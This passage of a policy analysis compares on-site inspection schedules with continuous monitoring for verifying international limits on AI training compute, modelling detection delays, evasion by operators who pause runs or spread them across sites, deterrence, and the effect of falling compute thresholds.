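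The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require much more, with every cluster above 16 H100-equivalent chips under continuous on-site verification. The methods may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work. If these can't provide enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. Each state must also update its register of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. The register shows where the chips are, but a hidden tenth of the illustrative site could finish three runs of 10^25 FLOP between updates.

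Belfield (2024) proposes a lighter scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would inspect only the largest clusters, and inspectors might examine a random selection of chips or racks for signs that remote monitoring had been tampered with. Random audits would also test a register that tracks each chip from factory to data centre.

Under the IAEA's sampling formula, if an operator has tampered with 1,000 of 100,000 chips, inspectors making such spot checks have to examine about 230 for a 90% chance of finding at least one tampered chip. If it has tampered with 10,000, about 23 are enough. Both figures assume that an inspector can always recognise a tampered chip.

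In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed restricting the chips themselves. Two of them explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that factories would make only chips that run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. Inspectors would look for forbidden chips, which are much easier to find after the fact than forbidden computations. Until the older chips went out of service, inspectors would also have to watch how operators used them.

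### Constant presence or spot checks?

Much of the disagreement between these proposals comes from their different thresholds. Belfield uses 10^26 FLOP, which the whole illustrative site would take 29 days to reach. Twelve visits a year would keep the gaps between visits just below that. The draft treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, which the site could reach in seven hours. Inspectors would have to visit more than 1,200 times a year to keep the gaps that short, so continuous monitoring is the only realistic choice.

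Other arguments favour a constant presence. Scher and colleagues think owners could get around today's remote monitoring, and they note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Monitoring also lets honest operators keep working. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a blogger who disclaims expertise, expects that a pause in training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better verification tools would let them reopen. A data centre that is switched off is easy to check, because any large use of power is suspicious, but its owner cannot use it.

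The case for lighter inspection is mainly political. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban differed only on the number of on-site inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept three. Twelve visits a year to one data centre would be more than the United States wanted for the whole Soviet Union.

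Lighter inspection is also more defensible if a treaty only has to stop very large runs. Members of the group behind the October proposal argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A few visits a year might be enough to find such a run, but not the much smaller runs that the draft treaty bans.

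The draft treaty gives inspectors less physical access to sites that matter for national security. In the models, any site where a visit is less likely to reveal a violation needs more frequent checks. That suggests checking these sites more often, which military owners are unlikely to welcome.

### A schedule for the illustrative site

A hidden tenth of the site takes 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 3 days to reach 10^24. The table uses these critical times as the longest acceptable average detection delay and assumes that every inspection reveals a violation under way. It also includes a 12-day delay, the break-even point between inspections and monitoring if monitoring a site costs as much as 30 visits a year.

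| Required average delay | Observed visits, one site | Hidden inspections, one site | Observed visits, ten sites | Cost of monitoring ten sites, in visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 days | 12 | 6 | 116 | 300 |
| 12 days | 30 | 15 | 295 | 300 |
| 3 days | 121 | 61 | 1,207 | 300 |

Visits cost less than half as much as monitoring when the delay is 29 days, but four times as much when it is 3 days. If visits miss 30% of violations, one site needs 17 visits for the 29-day delay and 173 for the 3-day delay, which makes monitoring more attractive.

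Resident inspectors also become reasonable when visits are about 3 days apart. If each visit takes two inspectors two days, including travel, 121 visits a year use 484 person-days, about the same as the 500 used by two residents who each work 250 days a year.

Combining sensors with visits is cheaper still. With hourly estimates of the site's computing, each with an independent error of 10%, Page's rule detects hidden use of a tenth of that computing in about 15 hours. If the operator has a 5% chance of secretly disabling the sensor, adding seven visits a year brings the average delay to 2.9 days, for the cost of 37 visits instead of 121. But an operator that knows its tampering has worked can run hidden work for 46 days between visits. Twelve visits a year reduce this to 28 days and raise the total to the cost of 42 visits. In 28 days, a hidden tenth could reach 10^24 FLOP but not 10^25.

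### Runs spread over several sites

The figures for ten sites assume that a state breaks the agreement at only one of them. That assumption is reasonable for stolen plutonium, but a training run can use chips in several places at once. A state that hid 1% of the computing at each of ten sites would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, compared with 290 days if it hid 1% at only one site.

Spreading a run in this way makes it faster, but it also puts part of the violation at every site, so a perfect visit to any of them reveals it. Twelve visits in total would keep the delay below 29 days, compared with 116 if the whole run used a hidden tenth of one site. However, inspectors may be less likely to notice a violation that uses 1% of a site than one that uses 10%.

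Sites outside the inspection system are a greater danger. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. Visiting the large sites more often would not make up for leaving out the small ones.

### If the evidence disappears

The delay games assume that a violation stays detectable, while Dresher's game assumes that it leaves no trace. Computing lies between the two, because the operations can't be observed afterward, but power records, saved copies of the model and staff members' memories can remain.

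An operator can also pause a training run, save its state and resume it later. If inspectors check only what the chips are doing during the visit, an operator who knows the date can stop the run that morning and restart it in the evening. Even a surprise visit gives the operator some warning while the inspectors get from the gate to the computer hall.

Reliable records reduce the number of visits an inspector needs. If a secret run takes 3 days and a tamper-proof meter keeps 90 days of readings, three evenly spaced visits between the annual checks will always find evidence of the run. Without records, the inspector needs 121 visits. The three visits may come long after the run has finished, so they can support punishment but can't prevent the model from being trained.

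Timely detection takes roughly the same number of visits under both assumptions. For a critical time of 29 days, the delay game requires 12 visits a year, and Dresher's game requires one in every period, or about 13. Announcing the dates is safe in the delay game with observed visits, but not when an operator can pause the violation or finish it between visits. A compute inspector should therefore keep the dates secret and avoid using up the year's quota early.

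### If a finished run can't be undone

The delay games also count every extra day before detection as equally harmful. A secret training run does much of its harm once the model is finished, so the inspector needs to find it before then, and a short average delay doesn't guarantee that.

This removes most of the advantage of hidden inspections. Six hidden inspections a year keep the average delay at 29 days, but they are about two months apart, so a 29-day run fits between two of them about half of the time. Twelve would interrupt the run about 95% of the time. Secrecy therefore halves the number of inspections needed to limit the average delay, but barely reduces the number needed to catch nearly every run.

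Inspectors also have to find a run early enough for governments to respond. If a run began just after one of twelve evenly spaced visits, inspectors would find it only about a day before it finished. If governments need a week to get the chips switched off, the site needs 16 visits. Even then, the state may keep a partly trained model that is nearly as good as the finished one.

Monitoring looks better when judged by a deadline than by an average, because a working sensor can detect a large violation on its first day. Small violations are still a problem, because a 10^24 FLOP run using 1% of the site's computing would often finish before Page's rule raised an alarm.

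### If nobody knows the payoffs

So far the schedule has followed from a technical target, the critical time. If the aim is deterrence, the number of inspections depends on how the penalty for a caught run compares with the gain from a successful one. The next table gives the number of hidden inspections needed, assuming a run is caught only if an inspection takes place before it finishes.

| Penalty compared with gain | Chance of detection needed | Inspections a year for a 29-day run | Inspections a year for a 3-day run |
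|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times as large | 10% | 2 | 13 |
| Equal | 50% | 7 | 61 |
| One-ninth as large | 90% | 12 | 110 |

The required number varies by a factor of six to eight, and nobody knows which row applies. A government that expected a secret model to give it a decisive advantage would belong in the last row or below it. Other states probably could not impose a penalty on the United States or China that would outweigh such a gain. For these states, a treaty should aim to catch nearly every run rather than rely on a small chance of detection.

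This uncertainty has less effect on the comparison between visits and monitoring. Once the parties have agreed on a required delay, that comparison depends only on each method's cost and effectiveness.

### If the threshold moves

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the 29 days shrink to about 10 after one year, which requires 37 visits a year to the site, and to about 3 after two years, which requires 113. Monitoring becomes cheaper than visits after about ten months. Even with the draft treaty's restrictions on research, a single discovery could make the scheduled visits too infrequent. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computing needed by a factor of seven.

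Faster arithmetic has a similar effect. The illustrative site uses 16-bit numbers at 40% of peak speed, while Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers at 50%. Those assumptions would make the site 2.5 times as fast. The critical time would fall from 29 days to 12, and the number of visits would rise from 12 to 31.

A treaty that fixed the number of visits would therefore soon be out of date. Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change the computing thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. After 30 days, the change needs approval from a council whose initial members are the United States and China. The inspection schedule needs the same flexibility. The parties could agree that inspectors must be able to find a run by the time it is, say, three-quarters complete, and recalculate the number of visits whenever the threshold or chip speed changes.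 If a tenth of the site were hidden and the limit were 10^25 FLOP, that rule would require 16 visits a year at today's speed and 42 if the site ran 2.5 times as fast.
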